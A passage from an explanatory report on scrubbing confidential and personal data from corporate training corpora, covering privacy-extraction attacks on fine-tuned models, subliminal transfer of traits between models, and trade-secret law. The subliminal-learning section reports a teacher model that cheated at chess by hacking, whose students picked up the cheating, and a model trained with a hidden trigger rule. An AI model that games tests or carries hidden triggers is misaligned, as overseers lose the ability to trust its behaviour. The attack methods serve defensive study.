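| 2,000 chips ran for 12 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, on 2 trillion tokens | 2,000 × 12 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ operations, then the rule above | 69 billion |
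| The saved model takes up 140 gigabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter | 140 × 10⁹ / 2 | 70 billion |
| The model has 80 layers, each 8,192 units wide | 12 × 80 × 8,192², a rule for standard designs | 64 billion |

The chip count might be in a request for computing time, the file size in a storage alert and the number of layers in a code file. The attacker-guided methods above edit one document at a time, so they would miss cases where two individually harmless documents together reveal the answer. A model trained on all the documents might make the connection.

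Vaguer numbers can help. If the note said "between 1 and 4 trillion tokens", the formula would give anything from 35 to 140 billion parameters. False numbers are riskier. Changing the token count to 3 trillion would lead a competitor to infer 47 billion parameters, but it would also teach the laboratory's own model something untrue. Readers may also recognise that details are false. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75 to 34 per cent, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

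### Why a list of what to remove is never complete

The hidden parameter count illustrates a general argument against scrubs that judge each word or phrase separately:

1. Such a scrub needs a description of what is sensitive, and applies it to one piece of text at a time.
2. Some facts follow from several pieces together, although no single piece reveals them.
3. Which combinations reveal a fact depends on what the reader already knows or can look up, and nobody can list all of that in advance.
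4. Hiding the fact requires breaking every combination that reveals it.
5. The scrub will therefore leave some revealing combinations intact, unless it removes so much that the text is no longer useful.

The arithmetic above shows that harmless pieces can combine. The argument depends more on the claim about readers' knowledge, which *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) defends at length. According to that paper, whether a passage is private depends on context outside the text, so no specification can pick out all the private information in free text. The paper concludes that scrubbing can reduce the risk by some unknown amount but can't justify a claim that the data is private.

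This argument applies only partly to adversarial anonymisation, because the attacker reads a whole document and can notice combinations within it. But the attacker can use only the information available to its model on the day of the scrub. A fact that the company publishes next year could reveal a secret when combined with details that were harmless at the time.

An incomplete scrub can still be good enough if it makes inference so costly or uncertain that few people will bother or be able to rely on the result. AURA's results suggest that a scrub can come close to meeting this standard against today's attackers. But cost alone is a weak defence when a search takes a few dollars, and it gets weaker with time. On the same 143 interviews, before Presidio had edited them, a model from April 2025 identified 42 per cent of the subjects, and one from July 2026 identified 95 per cent. Anyone who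 keeps a copy of a scrubbed corpus can try again with each new model.

Uncertainty gives people only limited protection, because models' confidence ratings often show which of their guesses are right. In Wen and Li's study, the six strongest attackers with web search were right in 18 to 45 per cent of all their guesses, but in 89 to 97 per cent of those they marked as high-confidence. Wrong guesses also do harm, since they attribute someone else's words to an innocent person.

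A guessed technical number is harder to confirm than a guessed name. An attacker can check a name against a web page, but no public page confirms the size of an unreleased model. A competitor who knows only that the model has between 35 and 140 billion parameters has learned much less than one who knows it has 70 billion. The exact number stays hidden only if the scrub has also dealt with every storage alert, code file or other source from which it can be worked out. Someone must first have recognised the number as a secret, which is harder when the secret is a combination of facts that are each well known.

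## What models trained on scrubbed text have been found to reveal

A company needs to know what a model trained on scrubbed text will reveal, as well as how many names and keys the scrub missed. The model may reveal less than the text does, because it doesn't memorise every detail left in, or more, because training combines thousands of documents that no single reader would read together.

### Three models to compare

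Measuring the effect of scrubbing requires a base model, a copy trained on the raw text and a copy trained on the scrubbed text. The base model is needed because an attacker can guess some details even when the model has seen neither text. Suppose an attacker can name the home city of 8 per cent of people using the base model, 20 per cent using the raw-text model and 11 per cent using the scrubbed-text model. Training on the raw text added 12 percentage points, and scrubbing prevented 9 of them. Without the base model for comparison, the 11 per cent would look like a bad failure of the scrub, although most of it is guesswork.

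The experimenters also need to list the sensitive details in the original text without using the scrubbing tool. If the same tool scrubs the text and counts the leaks, it will miss the same details both times. The two most complete studies each lack one part of this comparison.

### Three attacks on GPT-2

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Enron emails, European Court of Human Rights judgments and online reviews of healthcare providers. They attacked the fine-tuned models in three ways and did not count any detail that the base model could already produce.

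In extraction, an attacker who knows nothing about the training data lets the model write freely and collects any personal details that appear. GPT-2 Large, trained on the judgments, reproduced 23 per cent of the personal details in its training data in about 4 million tokens of output. Around 30 per cent of the details it produced were real. A detail that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

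In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has a sentence with a missing name, such as "[MASK] has the old logs", and tries to fill it in. The attacker has the model continue the text before the gap many times and collects 64 candidate names, then tries each in the gap and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This worked for 18 per cent of the names.

Inference is easier, because the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one. The attack picked the right candidate 70 per cent of the time on the judgments, 50 per cent on the emails and 28 per cent on the reviews, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. A colleague could use a staff directory as a similar list of candidates.

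To test scrubbing, Lukas and colleagues used two detection programs, including Presidio, to replace 21 kinds of detail with a placeholder. The table compares GPT-2 Large trained on the raw judgments with the same model trained on the scrubbed ones.

| Measure | Raw text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, share of details found | 23% | 0% |
| Reconstruction, share correct | 18% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates, share correct | 70% | 1% |
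| Recognising training sentences (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 16 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same software scrubbed the training text and counted the leaks. If it missed "june" in the training text, the model could learn the name and repeat it, and the software would probably miss it again in the output. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge using one detector for both jobs, and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks because such tools are known to miss details.

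The result in the fourth row doesn't depend on the detector. Given one sentence from the training data and one from elsewhere, the attack correctly identified the training sentence about 82 per cent of the time, even after scrubbing. The model had therefore retained a good deal about the text surrounding the removed details, where indirect identifiers remain.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The rise to 16 is large, but much of it probably reflects the missing details themselves. When the researchers masked personal details in the raw-text model's output, its perplexity was already 14. Adding random noise during training instead of scrubbing cut the success rates of extraction, reconstruction and inference to 3, 1 and 8 per cent, with a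 perplexity of 14.

### Invented patients and clients

When researchers invent the personal details, they know all of them and can be sure that the base model has never seen them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave the people asking them invented identities. A language model then extended each exchange with requests that need personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby hospital. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average.

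The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the raw conversations. They assumed an attacker who knows a person's name, can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and wants to learn the person's city, email address or date of birth.

The attack improves on ordinary guessing in two ways. It keeps many unfinished answers in play, because the right one may start badly. For example, "12/1" may look more likely than "12/3" at first, even if the model ends up preferring 12/31 to 12/11. For cities and dates, it then corrects for answers that the model would give about anyone. Each candidate C gets the score

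score(C) = log P(C | "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is") − log P(C | "The date of birth is")

A popular date is likely after both phrases, so its score is low. A date that the model associates with Todd Vasquez is much more likely after the first phrase than after the second.

The table gives the share of attempts on the medical conversations in which the attacker's first 50 guesses included the right answer. The researchers left out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model guessed for nearly everyone.

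| Detail | Name only, base model | Name only, fine-tuned | Redacted copy, base model | Redacted copy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.6% |

All the figures for fine-tuned models come from models trained on unscrubbed conversations. They show what scrubbing needs to prevent, but they don't measure how well it works.

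The attacker in the last two columns holds a copy of the conversation with the personal details removed. A company could create this situation by sharing a scrubbed corpus widely while it still runs an older model trained on the raw version. An attacker could then prompt the older model with the redacted text to recover the missing details. However, the attacker hardly needs the redacted copy. Someone who knew only the person's name and what such conversations generally look like found 22.3 per cent of cities and 21.1 per cent of email addresses, and most employees know what their company's messages look like.

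Fifty guesses is a generous limit for an attacker. With five guesses and the redacted copy, the attacker found 7.4 per cent of email addresses, compared with 0.7 per cent from the base model. This is still a real leak, because an attacker loses almost nothing by guessing an email address wrong.

Larger models leaked more. Furukawa and Oprea gave the attacker a short summary of each person's symptoms and five guesses at the email address. Fine-tuning lowered the attacker's success rate by 0.6 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. Three sizes from one family are too few to extrapolate from, but Lukas and colleagues also found more leakage from larger models in most of their tests. Leakage also varied by model family. Llama leaked email addresses at about the same rate as Qwen,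 while a DeepSeek model of similar size leaked very few.

The attack also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Furukawa and Oprea could fine-tune and query only through Google's public interface. Knowing only the name, the attacker found 13.2 per cent of email addresses within 50 guesses, up from 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Repetition had no consistent effect in this study, unlike in Lukas and colleagues' work, though no detail appeared more than about ten times.

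### What the scrub did to the answers

Furukawa and Oprea also scrubbed the conversations with Presidio and trained models on the result. They tested how useful these models were but did not attack them, so they did not measure what a model trained on scrubbed text still reveals. They were well placed to do so because they had invented every detail.

Presidio's errors give some idea of what such an attack might find. Presidio caught every email address, so a model trained on the scrubbed text would have had none to memorise. It left 38 per cent of locations unmasked, including many people's cities, which the model could still have learned. It gave another 9 per cent the wrong label. The paper describes nearly half of the locations as unmasked, apparently counting both groups.

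Presidio made the opposite error with dates. It masked every date of birth, but only 13 per cent of what it marked as dates belonged in that category. The rest included postcodes and medication quantities, and a medical assistant is supposed to learn those quantities. The same error could remove measurements and version numbers from research notes. The published error rates are almost identical for the medical and legal conversations, which is odd for such different texts and may be a mistake.

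Scrubbing did little harm on general measures. Perplexity rose from 2.37 to 2.47 for the medical model and from 2.25 to 2.37 for the legal one. Scrubbing did more harm on tasks that called for personal details. For example, if a user supplied a date of birth and asked for an email that included it, the model trained on scrubbed text would write a placeholder instead. The share of usable answers on such tasks fell from 100 per cent to 64.3 per cent for the medical model and 84.8 per cent for the legal one. Any answer without placeholders counted as usable, so these figures may be too high.

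An internal assistant that also produced placeholders would be irritating to use, since staff often ask who owns a system or whom to contact. Surrogates should avoid the problem, because the model would never see a placeholder in training, but they could lead it to answer with invented names. Furukawa and Oprea did not test surrogates.

### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Scrubbing always misses some details, so it matters whether removing the others makes those safer or more exposed. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found evidence of both in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result.

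In one experiment, researchers trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. Given the same set of prompts, the model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses also made the earlier ones easier to extract. The model trained on all the addresses revealed more than seven times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. This is a good argument for scrubbing even when some addresses will be missed, since removing most of them should also make the rest harder to extract.

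In another experiment, the researchers attacked a model, deleted from the training data every address it revealed, and trained the base model again on the remaining data. The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the first model had not. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same 25,000 prompts produced no new addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the result, because models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses.

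The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction before the deletion, since the first model gave them unusually high probability. The two experiments are compatible because deleting many addresses can reduce the total number that leak while changing which ones do. If last year's model did not reveal June Marsh's address, that is weak evidence that this year's won't, even if the only change to the corpus was the deletion of other people's details.

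Later training can also make a model reveal data it saw earlier. Borkar and colleagues found addresses that no prompt could extract soon after the model had seen them, but that became extractable after further training on similar ones, usually ones that shared a name. They identified 177 such cases, removed later text that contained the names in those addresses, and retrained. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking. A company that fine-tunes in stages should therefore test for leaks of everything the model has trained on, not just the latest batch. Surrogate addresses built from common first names might also make real ones extractable, although Borkar and colleagues did not test this.

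### Credentials in the output of code models

Code models were among the first to raise concern about leaked credentials. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) cites a study that found more than 2,000 hard-coded credentials in code written by Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. The paper traces them to the millions of secrets in the public code Copilot was trained on.

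That number is hard to interpret because only some of the strings a code model produces are copies of real credentials, and only some of those still work. The model was trained on many lines that assign a key to a variable, so it can also write plausible keys that never existed. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) uses the model's behaviour at each token to separate real secrets from invented ones and to guide the search for real ones. It recommends keeping credentials out of code and scanning training data with tools such as TruffleHog and GitGuardian's scanner.

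Both papers predate today's coding models, so they don't show how often current ones reproduce real keys. But the conditions that allow it remain, since some keys appear thousands of times in public web data and secret scanners miss many credentials. For an internal corpus, the most direct test is to prompt the trained model with the code that precedes each credential issued by the company's own systems and check whether the model outputs the exact credential.

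### A removed fact pieced together from hints

Everything above concerns strings that a detector could in principle have marked. But a model might also work out a fact that no document states, a worry raised earlier by the arithmetic on the hidden parameter count. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested for this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In their best-known experiment, each training example gave only the distance or direction between a known city and a hidden one, which had an invented label such as "City 50337". One example might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples.

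Afterwards they asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it any distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also use this knowledge to answer other questions. When asked which food was common there, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training example identified City 50337 as Paris, so deleting every statement of the secret would have left the training data unchanged.

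The same method worked on other kinds of hidden fact. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from an unnamed function could often write its definition, such as x + 14. Models trained on individual coin flips could give some indication of how biased the coin was. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than when it was trained on the examples, so a company can't rule out this kind of inference by testing what a model can infer from a few documents at a time.

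These results have several limits. The models often failed on more complicated functions, and they did poorly, though better than chance, when no label linked the examples. The researchers built each training set around the hidden facts, whereas in a company's files such hints are mixed with unrelated material. In 2024 they judged that models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts this way in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and models have improved a great deal since. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts stated in earlier training data to draw inferences about later examples.

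An internal corpus can meet the main condition by containing many consistent observations under one label. If the project name Heron appears beside thousands of step times, file sizes and chip counts, the model has the same kind of evidence about Heron that GPT-3.5 had about City 50337. Replacing Heron with the same pseudonym throughout would not help, because "City 50337" was also a meaningless label. Using a different replacement each time would make the observations harder to connect.

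### Traits that pass through filtered text

Even a careful reader would find no hint in the training text for the next effect. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, summarise the experiment as follows:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
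3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names owls, though neither the requests nor the answers in its training data mentioned animals. One proposed explanation is that a model's probabilities are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student that learns to favour those numbers would then come to favour owls as well. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

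Researchers have also disagreed about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and not with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the opening instructions in the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 50 per cent of the time when the prompt opened with the instructions used in training, and 13 per cent of the time when the researchers removed them.

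Feng and colleagues later showed that the effect also occurs with full fine-tuning, though it needs more examples. When trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student chose cats 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times was a poor substitute for new examples. This complicates a company's choice of training method, because LoRA reduced memorisation of text in earlier tests but makes hidden traits easier to pass on.

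The data doesn't have to be numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through all eight new training tasks tested, although the results for summarisation were uneven. A preference for whales passed through almost completely, while one for giraffes didn't pass through at all.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that matter more. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher scored 95.2 per cent. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that could be won only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9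 per cent for the base model.

The chess students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its possible next tokens, as well as on text. In some other tests, training on text alone was much less effective. The researchers taught one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 number lists with probabilities learned this hidden rule and answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time. A student trained on lists without probabilities needed 4.5 million examples and peaked at 17 per cent.

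Transfer depends most on whether the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński's team found no improvement in letter counting when a Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter is meant to remove every visible sign of its preference. Phantom transfer works across base models, but later researchers traced it to faint clues in the answers that careful readers can often spot, so better filtering might stop it.

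### Research logs written by AI

These results matter for any laboratory whose models write experiment logs, code comments or summaries. If the laboratory trains its next internal model on those logs, the new model may well share a base model with the one that wrote them, and it may have millions of distinct passages to learn from. Even if scrubbing removed every name, key and number from the logs, the new model could still pick up some of the older model's habits, possibly even a tendency to cheat on tests.

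It is much less certain whether confidential knowledge can pass between models the same way. The closest test used an arbitrary mathematical function defined by 420 numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model on the function, then tried to pass it to a student model through unrelated text. With the teacher's probabilities, the student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher. From text alone, the student learned only to answer in the right format. Logs normally store text, not probabilities, so an exact secret such as a tuned learning rate is unlikely to pass through logs that never mention it. A skill that the laboratory spent months training into a model could more plausibly leak, because the letter-counting result came from text alone.

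An outsider who obtained the logs would probably gain little of this unless their own model had the same base, which is possible if the laboratory built on a model that anyone can download. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen but don't show how often it does in practice. The effect might be weaker in real logs because they mix text from many people and models, or stronger because they contain discussion of the writer's actual work.

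A better detector of sensitive strings won't help, because no string carries the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a method called STIFLE and reports that it can identify and block the transfer of animal preferences without making the student worse at its task. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each log, so that the laboratory can leave out a model's logs when it trains another model from the same base.

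## Which technical details count as a protectable technique

A secret scanner can flag every string that starts with AKIA, but no such rule exists for research techniques, because someone first has to decide what counts as a technique. Roughly, it is a way of doing something, such as a training method, whose secrecy gives its owner an advantage. Trade-secret law defines this more exactly, since courts regularly have to decide which parts of a company's knowledge a rival may not take.

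### Three legal tests

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. The statutory definition, which govinfo, the US government's document service, publishes, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, methods and code. The information must pass three tests:

- People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
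- It has economic value, actual or potential, because they don't know it.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The EU's tests are nearly the same. They come from *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which gave member states their first common definition of a trade secret, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026). The first test depends on what people know "within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question". A training setting that appears only in the appendix of a technical paper is not a secret if specialists can easily look it up, even if the public doesn't know it. Anyone applying this test to research notes therefore has to know the research literature. Facts that a competitor could easily calculate from public figures also fail the test, as can happen with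 an undisclosed parameter count.

The third test is whether the owner tried to keep the technique secret. A laboratory that lets every contractor read its notes has a weaker claim than one that lets only a single team read them. A court might also question a company's claim that a method is secret if the company trained a widely used assistant on it.

### Confidential facts, skills and trivia

Companies treat far more information as confidential than the law protects as trade secrets. In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, confirmed that not all proprietary information is a trade secret. For example, the fact that June Marsh's promotion is on hold is confidential, but a rival laboratory would gain little by knowing it. A scrub should probably remove this fact anyway, so trade-secret law is too narrow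 to be the whole instruction for a scrub, though it suits techniques better.

The European Union's directive can't be used to stop people from using experience and skills that they gained honestly in their ordinary work. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* distinguishes personal skills from facts that an employee learned on the job, which can be trade secrets even if the employee only memorised them. An engineer who changes jobs can still use their skill at spotting a training run that is about to fail, but may not be free to reuse the old employer's tuned settings from memory.

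A company that trains a model on its files similarly wants the model to learn its engineers' skills but not their secrets. These are hard to separate because skills depend partly on remembered facts. For example, an engineer's skill may include knowing the learning rate above which a certain kind of run fails, and that number may be a secret.

Trivial facts are easier to classify. The fact that the Heron team meets on Tuesdays may be unpublished, but keeping it secret gives it no value, so it fails the second test. An internal corpus contains many facts like this.

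### Known parts in an unknown combination

A secret can consist entirely of public parts. The US definition explicitly includes compilations, and the test under the EU directive is whether people know the information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". In AI, for example, a configuration file lists the settings for a training run. Every value may appear in some published paper, but outsiders still don't know which values work together.

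Suppose a file has ten settings, and each has five sensible values in the published literature. There are then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible files. If it costs $1,000 to test one file on a small model, testing them all would cost almost $10 billion. However, if the settings don't affect one another, a rival can tune them one at a time, which takes only 10 × 5 = 50 tests and costs $50,000. The combination of settings is worth most when they interact strongly, and it may take many experiments to find out whether they do.

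The secret in such a file is the combination of values, so a scrub can't protect it by removing a single line. If the scrub deletes three of the ten values, a rival who reads the other seven has 5³ = 125 combinations left to try, at a cost of $125,000. Deleting all ten would protect the combination, but the company's own model would learn nothing about which settings to use.

### Knowledge of what failed

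In the original message, the engineer told a colleague not to bother with the second reward model. Neither legal definition mentions failed experiments, but the US one covers all types of scientific and technical information and counts potential value, which seems broad enough to include them.

Learning that an experiment failed is valuable to a rival because the rival can avoid repeating it. If the three-week experiment used 512 chips at $2 per chip per hour, it cost 512 chips × 504 hours × $2, or about $516,000. A rival saves that money only if it would otherwise have run the same experiment. If there was a one in ten chance of that, the expected saving is about $52,000. If the rival has already given up on the approach, the saving is zero. The value of the secret therefore depends on the rival's plans, which the engineer who wrote the message doesn't know.

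Knowledge of failures is also hard to separate from general skill. A former employee can't forget which approach made things worse, and a decision not to try it again leaves little evidence for a court to examine. The bigger problem for a scrub is that the company's own staff need this information. An assistant that has learned about the failure can save the next team three weeks, and removing the information loses that benefit.

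### Ten details in one research note

Suppose the engineer later writes up the project in more detail:

> In week 14 of Heron, we stayed with Adam. The long run held steady at a learning rate of 2.4e-5 with a batch size of 1,024. The data was 55 per cent code, 30 per cent mathematics and 15 per cent chat. We used 512 chips and scored 71.3 on our debugging test. We dropped the second reward model, which took three weeks and made things worse. Settings are in heron_final.yaml. Giving the model the hardest problems first stopped the late crashes. If the curve jumps, the last batch of data is the first thing to check.

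The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters. The table applies the first two legal tests to each detail. Everything the laboratory hasn't disclosed elsewhere passes the third test, assuming only the Heron team can read the note.

| Detail | Do specialists know it? | What a rival would gain | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, the training method | Yes | Almost nothing | Not a secret |
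| Learning rate of 2.4e-5 | Not the exact value | Between nothing and a good deal | Uncertain |
| Batch size of 1,024 | It is an ordinary choice | Almost nothing | Trivial by itself |
| Data mixture of 55, 30 and 15 per cent | No | The result of many trial runs | Secret technique |
| 512 chips | No | A clue to the laboratory's budget | Perhaps a trade secret, but not a technique |
| Score of 71.3 | No | Very little, without the test | Confidential only |
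| Failed reward model | No | Up to three weeks' work | Secret if rivals might try it |
| heron_final.yaml | No | Nothing from the name, a lot from the file | The file is a combination secret |
| Hardest problems first | Apparently not | A way to prevent crashes | Secret technique |
| Checking the last batch first | Yes, from experience | Very little | General skill |

A lawyer could dispute several of these judgments. For instance, the data mixture would be worth little if trial runs showed that any similar mixture worked just as well.

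Removing the numbers would be a poor way to scrub this note. It would remove the data mixture, but also the batch size and the test score, which hardly matter. It would leave in the remark about the hardest problems, which is probably the most valuable sentence in the note and contains only everyday words. The configuration file needs separate treatment because the note gives only its name, and the settings are stored in a code repository.

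An instruction to remove "techniques" is also too narrow, because it doesn't cover business information such as the cluster size. A competitor might well pay to learn the number of chips, but that number doesn't explain how to do anything. A laboratory that wants to hide its budget has to ask for that separately.

### The same number with three different verdicts

The learning rate has an uncertain verdict because its importance depends on what outsiders already believe. Consider three situations in which the note is exactly the same:

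- Published recipes for this kind of training recommend between 2e-5 and 3e-5. The number is routine, and a rival learns almost nothing from it.
- Everyone else's runs collapse above 1e-6. Heron held steady at 24 times that rate, so the number reveals that the laboratory has solved a problem its rivals still have.
- Outsiders don't know the training method, the batch size or the kind of model. The number is nearly worthless to them, because a learning rate that suits one setup can ruin another.

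In information theory, a rival who gave a detail probability p beforehand gains −log₂ p bits of information by learning it. A rival who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the learning rate was 2.4e-5 gains 1 bit, while one who put the chance at one in a thousand gains about 10. The probability p describes the rival's beliefs, so nobody can calculate it from the note. Even if they could, the number of bits wouldn't settle what the detail is worth, because a random file identifier carries far more bits than a learning rate and no competitor would want it.

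Verdicts can also change over time. Suppose a rival publishes a paper on 3 March showing that training on the hardest problems first prevents crashes. The remark in the Heron note was probably a trade secret until then, but it stops being one once specialists have read the paper. The laboratory can't complain if the rival found the method independently, because EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* lists independent discovery as a lawful way to acquire a secret. A scrub in February should therefore have removed the remark, but one in April should leave it in, since removing it would only deprive the company's model of published information.

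Published details rarely become secret again, but a detail's value can rise as well as fall. The failed reward model might interest nobody this year and several companies next year, if they take up the same approach. A company that trains a new model every few months would have to reconsider both what it removed last time and what it left in.

Often only part of a method becomes public. In a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive described reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and are then trained on their own reasoning. He said that OpenAI made this innovation first and that Anthropic had made others. He expected the approach to extend to many more tasks, but said so "without being too specific". Scrubbing everything about reasoning models would remove public knowledge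 along with whatever Amodei was holding back.

### Secrets of a few lines

In the same interview, Amodei said he was concerned about industrial espionage against American AI companies. He said of their algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking for more government help with security. But the figure is plausible, because he had spoken earlier of models that cost $1 billion or more to train, and a small change that made a $1 billion training run 10 per cent cheaper would save $100 million.

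The Heron team's discovery about the hardest problems might take only one line of code:

`items.sort(key=score, reverse=True)`

A line of code that sorts a list from the highest score to the lowest could also appear in an accounting program, to put the largest invoices first. To judge whether the line reveals a protectable technique, a reader would have to know what the items are, what happened to the training run and whether other laboratories had already tried it.

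Such a secret may not stay valuable for long. Amodei also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, it falls by 10 per cent in about four weeks (4⁻ᵗ = 0.9 gives t ≈ 0.076 years), so a rival who never learned the secret might match the saving within a month through other improvements. This rate is an industry average, and some discoveries stay ahead for longer. But many secrets are probably worth most when they are new, before anyone has had time to record them as secrets.

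### How precisely an owner must name its secret

Courts also struggle to decide exactly what a company's secret is, even though they can hear witnesses and take years to decide. In the Quintara case, two Californian companies that analyse DNA sequences fell out in 2019. Quintara accused Ruifeng of taking nine trade secrets, which it described in terms such as "marketing plan", software code, and customised reagents and protocols.

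The trial judge ordered Quintara to number its secrets and list the specific elements of each, like the claims at the end of a patent. Quintara expanded its descriptions from a few sentences to one or more paragraphs each and split two of the secrets into four, bringing the total to eleven. The judge still struck out nine, including all the technical ones, and left only a database of customer profiles and a database of vendors. Quintara later dropped its claim about the vendor database, and a jury found for Ruifeng on the customer database.

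In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed the order that struck out the nine secrets. It held that the federal law, unlike California's, doesn't require an owner to identify its secrets precisely at the start of a case. The owner must eventually do so, in enough detail to separate each secret from what people skilled in the trade already know. Categories and "catchall" phrases aren't enough. Whether a description is precise enough is a question of fact, usually decided at trial or in a ruling shortly before it. *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (2025), a guest post on the patent law blog Patently-O, criticises this part of the decision because it could leave the question to a jury and creates uncertainty for courts and companies.

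By this standard, "remove our training methods" is a poor instruction for a scrub because it names a category without identifying which methods are secret. The court explained that owners avoid being more precise because an exact description would show a rival where the real secrets are. It therefore expects the two sides to refine the list of secrets over several rounds while they exchange evidence, and a judge can limit who sees it. A company that writes precise instructions for a scrub has to arrange that protection itself for every reviewer and program that receives them.

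### AI companies' lawsuits so far

Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are filing more trade-secret lawsuits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology. The best-known suits have not yet established which AI techniques qualify as trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused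 because xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

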